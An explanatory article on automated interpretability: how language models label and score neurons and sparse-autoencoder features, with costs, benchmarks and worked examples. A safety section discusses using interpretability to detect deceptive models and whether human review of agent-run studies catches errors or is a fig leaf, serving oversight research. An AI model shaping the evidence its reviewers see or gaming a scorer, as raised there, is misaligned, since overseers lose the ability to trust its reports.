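# Automated interpretability: how humans and AI models divide the work of explaining neural networks

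## Neurons, features and the work of explaining them

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain the inner workings of other AI models. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks have learned. A network's rules form during training, as billions of numbers are adjusted to fit the data, and no person writes them. A researcher can read all of these numbers and still not know what they are for. People used to work this out by studying one small part of a network at a time. Language models now do much of this work. They write short descriptions of the parts, choose and run experiments, and in some recent projects do most of a study themselves. People design the methods and judge the results.

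### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which a stack of layers revises one after another. The model uses the final version to predict the next token. Each layer includes neurons, which each take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and apply a fixed nonlinear function to it. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. In their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. In looser usage, a neuron fires when its activation is large.

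In some models, a neuron's negative activations are also meaningful. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. One of its neurons activates most positively on phrases like "eastern sierra" and "east coast", and most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were also active on text with no biblical content. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations.

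For this reason many researchers study features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, a fixed mixture of many numbers, which researchers treat as one unit of meaning. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, a hidden state $h$ goes in and an approximation $\hat{h}$ comes out:

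$$z = \mathrm{Encoder}(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_{f} z_f\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is feature $f$'s direction, $z_f$ is its activation (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant offset. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ toward $h$ while keeping almost all the $z_f$ at zero. The method relies on any given text involving only a few of the things a model can recognize. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced a public collection of SAEs for two small models, gives the example that a model will use the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein but probably not for an omelette recipe. The researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find, so the features have no names at first.

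Feature 1 in a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, can serve as an example throughout. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up such features, shows it active on 0.082% of tokens, or about one in 1,200. Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating interpretability with agents* gives a human label for it. A label is a short description of what a neuron or feature responds to or does. According to this one, the feature fires on "so" or "thus" when they begin "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" when it begins "to date". Neuronpedia also lists the next tokens that the feature makes more likely. "Date" and "far" come first, and the list includes the German *bisher* ("so far"). So the feature is active on the first word of a stock phrase and makes the second word more likely.

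A researcher could check this by steering, which means changing an activation by hand and watching the output. To steer with a feature, the researcher adds a multiple of its direction to the hidden state, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$, and lets the model continue generating text.

Language models have labeled the same feature at least twice. Delphi, a widely used labeling program, produced "The phrase 'so far'", which is correct but leaves out "to date". The label on Neuronpedia, written by OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, is "phrases emphasizing continuity or progression in narratives", which is too broad because it would fit many sentences in a novel. None of the three labels, including the human one, describes the feature's effect on the next word.

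Researchers still disagree about whether neurons or SAE features are the better thing to explain. Either way, there are a great many of them.

### Why hand labeling cannot keep up

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, 458,752 in all. To get a human standard for comparison, Choi and colleagues tried out four expert annotators and had the one with the best scores label 100 neurons. That took six hours, or 3.6 minutes a neuron. At the same pace the whole model would take some 27,500 hours, nearly 14 years of full-time work. The annotator described only one end of each neuron, positive or negative. Doing both would double the figure. (A language model did both for about five cents a neuron.)

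Collecting the evidence is quick by comparison. *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* describes running 4 million text samples through a sister model with the same number of neurons and keeping the 32 strongest examples for each neuron. This took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, whereas reading the resulting 14 million snippets takes years.

SAEs make explaining every feature by hand even less practical. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million features, though Google DeepMind notes that many probably overlap. At 3.6 minutes per feature, explaining them all would take one person 900 years of full-time work. Even simpler tasks leave most features unlabeled. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts only had to sort features into five diagnostic categories, without writing descriptions. They labeled 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, covering 233 distinct features, or 1.4% of a dictionary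 of 16,384. Each newly trained model also requires a new set of labels.

### Seven jobs and four stages

Writing labels is only one of the jobs in explaining a network. It helps to separate seven:

1. Choosing the question, such as how a model keeps track of time in a story, or whether it has learned to deceive.
2. Choosing the unit to study: a neuron, a feature, or a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out one task.
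3. Gathering evidence. For the "so far" feature this means collecting passages on which it fires and passages on which it does not.
4. Proposing a label.
5. Testing the label on new text, or by steering.
6. Judging whether the result is good enough to believe.
7. Acting on it, for instance by retraining a model or holding back its release.

People once did all of these tasks, with ordinary scripts to help. AI models have taken them over in roughly four stages. The later stages have not replaced the earlier ones, and researchers still label by hand when they need a standard for comparison.

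| Job | Hand labeling | One-shot labeling | Agents that choose experiments | Agents that run whole studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People | People set the goal, agents the sub-questions |
| Choosing the unit | People | People, often "all of them" | People or agent | Agents |
| Gathering evidence | People and scripts | Scripts that people wrote | Agent | Agents |
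| Proposing a label | People | Model | Agent | Agents |
| Testing it | People | Second model | Agent | Agents, often against a score that people chose |
| Judging the result | People | People, from scores and samples | Agent first, then people | People, from the agents' results |
| Acting on it | People | People | People | People |

One-shot labeling means writing a label from a fixed set of evidence in a single pass. It became the standard approach in 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented machine-written labels for every neuron in GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the division of labor in *Automated Interpretability*. The network under study is the subject model. A second model, the explainer, receives passages together with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. A third model predicts the activations from the explanation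 alone, and the closer those predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score. Models thus took over both proposing and testing labels, while people still picked the texts and decided how many examples the explainer would receive.

At the third stage, humans also hand over the choice of experiments to an interpretability agent, a language model with tools that revises its hypotheses as results come in. MAIA, an early agent that Atkinson and Feucht also describe, studies vision models. It starts from a question such as what a certain neuron responds to. It can find the images that activate the neuron most, generate a new image or edit an old one, check the resulting activation, and use it to plan the next experiment. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built for text works in a similar loop. In one case, the evidence suggested that a feature responded to the word "video".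 Unlike an explainer with a fixed set of examples, the agent could test this by writing new sentences. It wrote some about music videos, which it predicted would not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature had to do with recorded evidence.

Newer agents do even more of the work. HYVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), writes a test plan that states in advance which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. It then writes and runs the code and does the first round of judging without a person, accepting the hypothesis or rejecting it and forming a new one. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the agent also picks the unit. It receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the one feature out of 131,072 that best represents it. People supply the concept and withhold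 the final test from the agent.

The fourth stage is recent, and its best-documented example comes from alignment research more broadly. For *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one research problem. Each copy had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned a score for every idea it tried. People provided the problem and the score, some background knowledge, and a deliberately vague starting point for each copy. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's own researchers use agents. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

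People seem to keep their role in the bottom rows of the table, but the job of judging has changed. Someone who labels by hand has read the evidence, and someone who checks a one-shot label can at least look at the examples the explainer saw. Once an agent picks the experiments, the reviewer sees the evidence the agent chose to collect, and at the fourth stage may see mainly a write-up of it.

### Why it matters for safety

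A model's answers may not reveal how it arrived at them. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it might be hard to tell from outputs alone whether a model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, and gave this as a reason to study the model's internals. The company hoped eventually to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after release.

That July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made the idea part of a formal plan. It announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at enormous scale. To check that such a system was safe, OpenAI proposed to automate the search for problematic behavior and for "problematic internals (automated interpretability)". It also planned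 to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods would catch them. Automated interpretability was thus meant to serve as a check on AI systems whose work people could no longer evaluate unaided.

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and reassigned its staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly pledged. OpenAI continued to pursue the team's central goal under other leaders. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have a full automated researcher, which could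 also work on alignment, by March 2028.

### Bottleneck or fig leaf

In all of these arrangements, a person reads and approves the output near the end. What that person contributes is an empirical question, and two terms help to state it precisely.

Human review is a *bottleneck* if results wait on it and it catches errors, so removing it would make the work faster but worse. Review is a *fig leaf* if the reviewer would have approved the result even if it were wrong. Slow review can also be a fig leaf, since a reviewer who spends a week on every report and then approves all of them delays the project without catching errors.

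The second definition is close to a standard that Barez proposes for explanations in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. By that standard, a good explanation lets an expert notice when something is wrong, and one that makes people trust a wrong answer has failed, however convincing it sounds. The label about "continuity or progression in narratives" shows why this standard is hard to meet. A reviewer who reads it beside a few passages containing "so far" will probably accept it, since nothing in the passages contradicts it. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to test sentences that clearly show narrative progression but contain neither "so far" nor "to date", and check whether the feature stays inactive. This takes a few minutes per label, which is the time automation was meant to save.

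Researchers cannot tell from approval rates in ordinary work whether reviewers are checking carefully, because a reviewer who approves everything leaves the same record as a careful one whose colleagues make no mistakes. They can learn more from cases where somebody already knows the answer. For example, they can train a behavior of their choosing into a test model and see whether an investigation finds it. They can also mix wrong labels in with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones the reviewers send back.

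## Writing a label for a neuron or feature

Most of the work in one-shot labeling is routine. A script runs text through the subject model, records the activations, picks some passages and pastes them into a prompt. The explainer replies with a sentence or two, which the script stores as the label. Before the script runs, people choose the text, how to select the passages, the layout of the prompt and the explainer. These choices affect the wording so much that two reasonable setups can produce very different labels for the same feature.

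### From text to a stored label

Delphi, the program that labeled the "so far" feature, is a typical example. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The script can label a feature only if it fires on the sample text, so which features can get a label depends on the text chosen. The team used 10 million tokens of web text. A feature as common as the one for "so far" would fire about 8,200 times in a sample of that size, but many features are much rarer. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30% fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. With text closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%.

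For each feature, the script then selects 40 passages of 32 tokens. The team expected such short passages to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text, but accepted this because longer passages would have meant fewer examples or a more expensive explainer.

Next comes the formatting. Delphi puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires, as in this example from its prompt:

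`and he was <<over the moon>> to find`

The prompt lists the strength of each marked token below the passage, here 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". The explainer's instructions are to look for what the marked tokens and their surroundings have in common, ignore uninformative examples, and finish with one short interpretation. The prompt also includes worked examples, one of which combines "over the moon" with "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" and has the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

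Finally, the script saves the label. A typical record on Neuronpedia shows that GPT-4o-mini wrote "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history" at the request of a bot, and that nobody has scored the label. Some features have more than one label. For one feature of a Llama model on Neuronpedia, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "databases and data collection", while OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a longer label about sentences that use verbs like "includes" to list what a resource contains. The record doesn't show whether the topic or the sentence pattern is the more accurate description.

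### The 2023 study of GPT-2

The procedure comes from a May 2023 study by Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills's team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most, because they had found that these worked better than random texts. They formatted each text as a column of tokens, with an activation from 0 to 10 beside each token.

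Few of the labels were good. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had labels scoring at least 0.8, where 1 means a perfect prediction of the neuron's activations. *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* puts the count at 5,203, or 1.7%, at a threshold of 0.7. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and scores were lower in later layers and in larger subject models.

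GPT-4 was part of the problem, since people still wrote better labels, but so were the neurons. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which the team searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to explain, instead of using its individual neurons. The directions it found scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimized this score, so the comparison favors the directions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that single neurons were the wrong thing to label.

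The study is dated, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the average label has improved a great deal. But the study's prompt format is still in use. Neuronpedia's records have a tag for OpenAI's pairs of tokens and activations, and it appears even on some labels written by much newer models.

### A simpler prompt and a lower price

Delphi's main change to the prompt was to keep the passage whole and highlight the important tokens. OpenAI's format puts an activation value after every token, which makes the text hard to read. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce tested both layouts on Llama neurons, with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, and found that highlighting tokens gave better-scoring labels than listing every activation.

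Other refinements improved labels less. Paulo and colleagues scored labels by whether another model could use them to tell correctly marked passages from wrongly marked ones. A random label scores about 0.51. Showing the explainer the activation strengths raised the median score from 0.75 to 0.76. Going from 10 examples to 40 raised it from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 examples brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step slowed labeling without improving the labels, and in Choi and colleagues' tests it made them worse. A larger explainer helped up to a point. Llama 3.1 scored 0.70 with 8 billion parameters and 0.76 with 70 billion, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeler both scored 0.75.

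The price fell much further than the scores rose. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the open research group behind Delphi, estimated the cost of labeling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features:

| Method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Delphi with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 |
| Delphi with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 |
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 |

Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. EleutherAI calculated that writing a million labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3,400. Scoring them on five passages each cost $96,000 with OpenAI's method and $2,540 with the new one. Paulo and colleagues later estimated that writing the labels alone would cost $200 per million features with Llama 3.1 70B. At that rate, labeling the 30 million features of Gemma Scope would cost about $6,000.

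### Strongest examples or a range of strengths

Producing a label is easy compared with deciding which passages to show the explainer. Researchers usually choose the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, because its meaning should be clearest there. They can instead sample from all the passages on which it fires, including those where it fires weakly.

Paulo and colleagues give an example where the choice of passages shown to the explainer changes the label. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B fires strongly on the word "buffer". The explainer saw the strongest passages and concluded that the feature stood for a buffer in the sense of "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", in settings from chemistry to data processing. When it saw a sample of all the passages, it wrote a broader label that covered both "spatial or temporal separation (buffers,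 zones, or cushions)" and "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television vampire slayer. So the feature has at least as much to do with a string of letters as with the idea of protection. Another model picked out the correctly marked passages 95% of the time using the broader label, against 80% with the narrower one. A person who checked the narrower label only against the strongest passages would have had no reason to doubt it.

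For another feature, in layer 32, the wider sample produced a worse label. The strongest passages led to "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved, often mentioning leftovers", which scored 0.89. The sample of all passages led to a label about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.57, barely better than chance. EleutherAI had noticed that weak activations are often less related to what a feature seems to represent, and in this case the weak activations apparently obscured the pattern.

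The wider samples did better on average, with median scores of 0.77 for passages drawn evenly from each band of strength and 0.76 for a random draw, compared with 0.73 for the strongest passages alone. The test passages also came evenly from all ten bands, which somewhat favors the wider samples. Which choice is better depends on what the label is for. Choi and colleagues used only the strongest passages, but sometimes found that the behavior they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations. A common compromise is to mix the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range.

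### Adding near misses

However the passages are sampled, the feature fires on all of them, so they can show an explainer that its label is too narrow but not that it is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explainer has only seen "don't stop", more examples of the feature firing will correct its label. But if it labels the feature "the word 'stop'", every further example will seem to confirm the mistake. To correct this label, it would need a passage such as "the bus stop", where the word appears but the feature doesn't fire.

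Researchers call such passages contrastive examples. The clearest recent test comes from image models. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the neuron's strongest images contain a cat, and an explainer may label it "cat". To prevent this, the team pairs each strong image $x^+$ with a near miss $x^-$, the most similar image on which the neuron's activation $a$ is below its average $\mu$:

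$$x^- = \underset{x:\ a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

Here $\phi$ turns an image into a list of numbers representing its content, and the angle brackets measure how similar two lists are. The near miss for a cat in a carton might be a cat on a sofa. The explainer sees a grid of strong images beside a grid of near misses and must describe what is present in the first and absent from the second.

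The same idea helps when a program picks the best label from a list of candidates. Bouanani and colleagues subtract from each strong image the part that it shares with its near miss:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

They then choose the label that best matches the average of what remains, giving more weight to images with stronger activations. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. A value that is too low leaves the cat in, while one that is too high also removes whatever the concepts of "cat" and "carton" have in common. They report more specific and accurate labels on everyday photographs and in a model that classifies skin lesions, where the relevant cues are subtle.

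For text the evidence is less direct. In 2023, OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise the label based on the neuron's activations on them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relabels features using ten documents on which they fire and ten on which they don't, to get more precise descriptions. Ma and colleagues observe in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) that labels tend to be too broad, and they use sentences similar to the activating ones to expose this. Such near misses are still used more often to test labels than to write them.

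Broad labels also make features hard to distinguish. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a label can be correct and still fail to identify its feature, because it fits many others equally well. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The first feature responds to page-styling code and the second to code that sets up databases, but someone searching the labels for either would have trouble telling them apart.

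### Describing causes or effects

All of these labels describe what makes a feature fire. A feature also changes what the model writes next, and a label based on activating passages can miss this completely, as all three labels for the "so far" feature did.

EleutherAI found a more extreme case in a small model called Pythia. A feature fired on a mix of function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer at first found no pattern. It revised its answer after reading a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself". The feature promotes female pronouns and fires wherever one might come next. An explainer with only the activating passages would have to work out where the model is likely to predict a female pronoun.

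Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways of collecting this kind of evidence. The cheaper one needs no text at all. It takes the feature's direction $d_f$ and applies the model's own final step, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_f)$$

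LayerNorm rescales the direction, and the matrix $W_U$ produces the scores. The explainer then receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, a form of steering, runs 32 short random passages through the model twice, the second time with the feature held at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

The study tested the labels on both inputs and outputs. For inputs, a model wrote sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature according to its label. For outputs, a judge saw three sets of text, one produced by steering with the feature and two by steering with other features, and chose the set that best matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For features of the hidden state in Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly for 49% of the ordinary labels and 55–57% of the output-based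 ones. On the input test, the ordinary labels usually did better.

Using both kinds of evidence worked best, with gains of 6–10% over the best single method on Gemma-2. For example, one feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes words related to war, which together suggest trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars. In a manual comparison of the two labels for 100 features, 41% of the pairs had much the same meaning. In 23% the labels complemented each other, in another 23% the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Placing the two labels side by side worked better than having a model merge them into one summary.

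Output-based labeling can also describe features that ordinary labeling has to skip. Researchers took 1,850 features that had never fired on Neuronpedia's text and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the hidden state, but only 9% of those from the output of the neurons. The approach can only describe effects that show up as words. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text, for example, may not promote any particular word.

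There is a strong case for using output-based evidence when a label will guide steering, because a label that describes only inputs may not predict what steering will do. The vocabulary calculation also takes very little compute, so there is not much reason to leave it out.

### General and specially trained explainers

Delphi works with any capable language model. Choi and colleagues instead trained an explainer for the job, using the fact that a model asked several times will give several different labels. Here are five candidates for one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its strongest passages included a shareholder notice in capitals ("ABLE TO OBTAIN"), a bug report marked "NOTABUG" and an Italian sentence containing *stabilito* ("established"):

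| Candidate label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |

Four of the five labels are poor, and a pipeline that generated only one label would probably have stored a poor one. The scores come from a second model, much as in OpenAI's study.

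The team turned this selection into training data by generating 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons with GPT-4o-mini and keeping the best. It then trained GPT-4o-mini to produce labels like them. Without this training, GPT-4o-mini would have needed 150 attempts to match what the trained version achieved in 50. The team then labeled both ends of every neuron's activation range in the model, choosing the best of 25 attempts each time. The whole job cost about $21,000, a quarter of it for scoring. Another version, with only 8 billion parameters, did slightly better than the trained GPT-4o-mini.

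On the 100 neurons that the human expert had also labeled, the automated labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, and the automated label scored higher on 75 of them. Two features of the test weaken this as evidence of superhuman labeling. The expert could revise labels against the scorer but tried about three per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The scorer had also learned from machine-written labels. With a general model as the scorer, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated label scored higher on 65 neurons. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer may come to give high scores to wording that means little to a person. The comparison does show that an inexpensive explainer can roughly match a careful expert on this score, across a whole model.

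He and colleagues extended this training with SAEExplainer, which receives the feature's direction instead of example passages. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts to fit each label. The label whose texts activate the feature most becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible label that does worse becomes the rejected one. After two rounds of training on such pairs, one label changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to a description of building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy. With the new label, the share of generated texts that activated the feature rose from 0% to 100%.

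The authors compared the result with labels by general models, counting how often texts written from a label activated the feature. These are the figures for the earlier of the two layers they tested in each subject model:

| Explainer | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 54% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 56% | 44% |
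| SAEExplainer | 46% | 58% | 54% |

For the two smaller subject models, most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o-mini with a newer general model. Special training mattered more for the largest one. SAEExplainer also had an advantage in this test, which closely resembles the reward it was trained on. Its labels tend to be long and full of specific terms, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer labels do well on such tests because the texts written from them are more likely to include a word that activates the feature.

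SAEExplainer's training also has to start from a version of the model it explains, so that the feature's direction fits into the explainer's hidden state. Each new subject model therefore needs a newly trained explainer, whereas Delphi can use the same prompt for a new model.

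## Scoring a label automatically

Automatic scores largely decide which labels people read. Choi and colleagues use them to select among candidate labels, and SAEExplainer uses them in training. For nearly all such scores, a language model acts as the judge. It is given the label but not the activations and predicts something about the feature, and a script compares the prediction with what the feature actually did. The scores differ in what the judge predicts and on which text, and both choices affect what a high score means.

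### Simulation

Simulation is the method from OpenAI's GPT-2 study, in which the judge predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$, over all tokens of all test passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

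A bar marks an average. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Here is an invented example for the "so far" feature:

| Token | Nobody | has | so | far | complained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. Multiplying each token's two deviations from 2 and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 42 + 0 + 4 = 52. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the real activations and 62 for the predicted ones, so $r = 52/\sqrt{48 \times 62} \approx 0.95$. The judge missed the activation on "far" and predicted one on "has" that didn't occur, but "so" alone contributes 42 of the 52. A high simulation score therefore mainly shows that the judge could use the label to find the strongest activations. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring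 Explanations Without Reading Them* that the correlation stays the same if every prediction doubles or rises by a constant, so a high score doesn't require the right values.

The choice of test passages also affects the result. OpenAI mixed the passages that activate a neuron most with random ones, because random text alone would contain few activations. On such a mix, a judge can do well by recognizing the strong passages, even if it can't tell which of their tokens matter. Chen separates the two skills with an identity:

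$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' averages. The share of the variation that lies between passages is $\eta^2$ for the real activations and $\hat\eta^2$ for the predictions. For 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288. Predicting each passage's average activation for every token in it would get exactly that score, whereas GPT-4's predictions got 0.160. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity throughout the first five passages in OpenAI's files scores 0.227, because the files list the strongest passages first. GPT-4 didn't see that order, so it couldn't have used it, but a simulation score from such a mix is still hard to interpret without $r_w$.

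### Detection and fuzzing

A typical SAE feature is at zero almost all the time, so most of what a label can predict is whether the feature fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat the label as a yes-or-no test. In detection, the judge receives the label and five shuffled passages, and answers 1 or 0 for each. Given a label about American football positions, especially the tight end, it should accept a sentence about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The usual summary is balanced accuracy:

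$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ and $FN$ count the firing passages that the judge accepts and rejects, while $TN$ and $FP$ count the non-firing passages that it rejects and accepts. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Some benchmarks report plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score this way in SAEBench, a common test suite for SAEs. If only a few passages fire, a judge can reach a high plain accuracy by always answering no.

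Fuzzing, which the Delphi team used to compare prompts, tests whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. The judge should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about" in a sentence about offensive line coaches.

A label can do well on one test and badly on another. A high fuzzing score suggests that the label names the right kind of token, and a high detection score suggests that it names the right kind of passage. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked, the judge agreed that the label covered it. But nearly every English passage contains such a verb, so the label didn't help the judge pick out the passages on which the feature fires. A label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation,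 because a judge can recognize a marked link without knowing which parts of it the feature will fire on.

Another practical weakness of fuzzing is that the marks can reveal the answer. Chen examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for 500 GPT-2 features. A rule that ignores the label and counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had taken the tests averaged 0.838. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked reached 0.979, because most passages where the feature fired had their strongest token in the middle. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, and the 0.979 figure depends on a guess about where the wrong marks fell. Current versions of Delphi have similar regularities. The language models don't seem to have relied on the middle token, though only a few passages could test this, and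 whether they relied on mark counts is an open question.

One control is to shuffle the labels among the features and score the same passages again. Chen did this for simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, on passages cut at random points. The correct labels scored 0.331 and the shuffled ones 0.013. That gap is much better evidence that the judge used the labels than a higher score without a control would be.

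### Embedding, surprisal and generation

An embedding score replaces the judge with a small model that turns any text into a list of numbers representing its content. If $\phi$ is that model, $E$ the label, $x^+$ a random firing passage and $x^-$ a random non-firing one, the score is the probability that the firing passage lies closer to the label:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\left[\cos(\phi(E),\phi(x^+)) > \cos(\phi(E),\phi(x^-))\right]$$

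Embedding scoring works if the feature follows a topic. For a feature that fires on words such as "plus", Paulo and colleagues report a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of 0.43. The simulation judge could locate "plus" in sentences about building costs and potato bread, but those sentences have little in common with the feature's label, which is about logical operators and conjunctions.

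Surprisal scoring measures how much a label helps a language model predict a passage. For each passage $x$, it computes the gain $\log p(x \mid E) - \log p(x \mid E_0)$, where $E$ is the label and $E_0$ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the probability that this gain is larger for a firing passage than for a non-firing one.

Cost is a large part of the appeal of the simpler scores. Paulo and colleagues' estimates for 100,000 features, with 100 passages each, are as follows:

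| Score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Detection | $588 |
| Embedding | $50 |

The figures for simulation, fuzzing and detection are based on using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The cheaper form of simulation needs probabilities that providers of closed models don't usually release.

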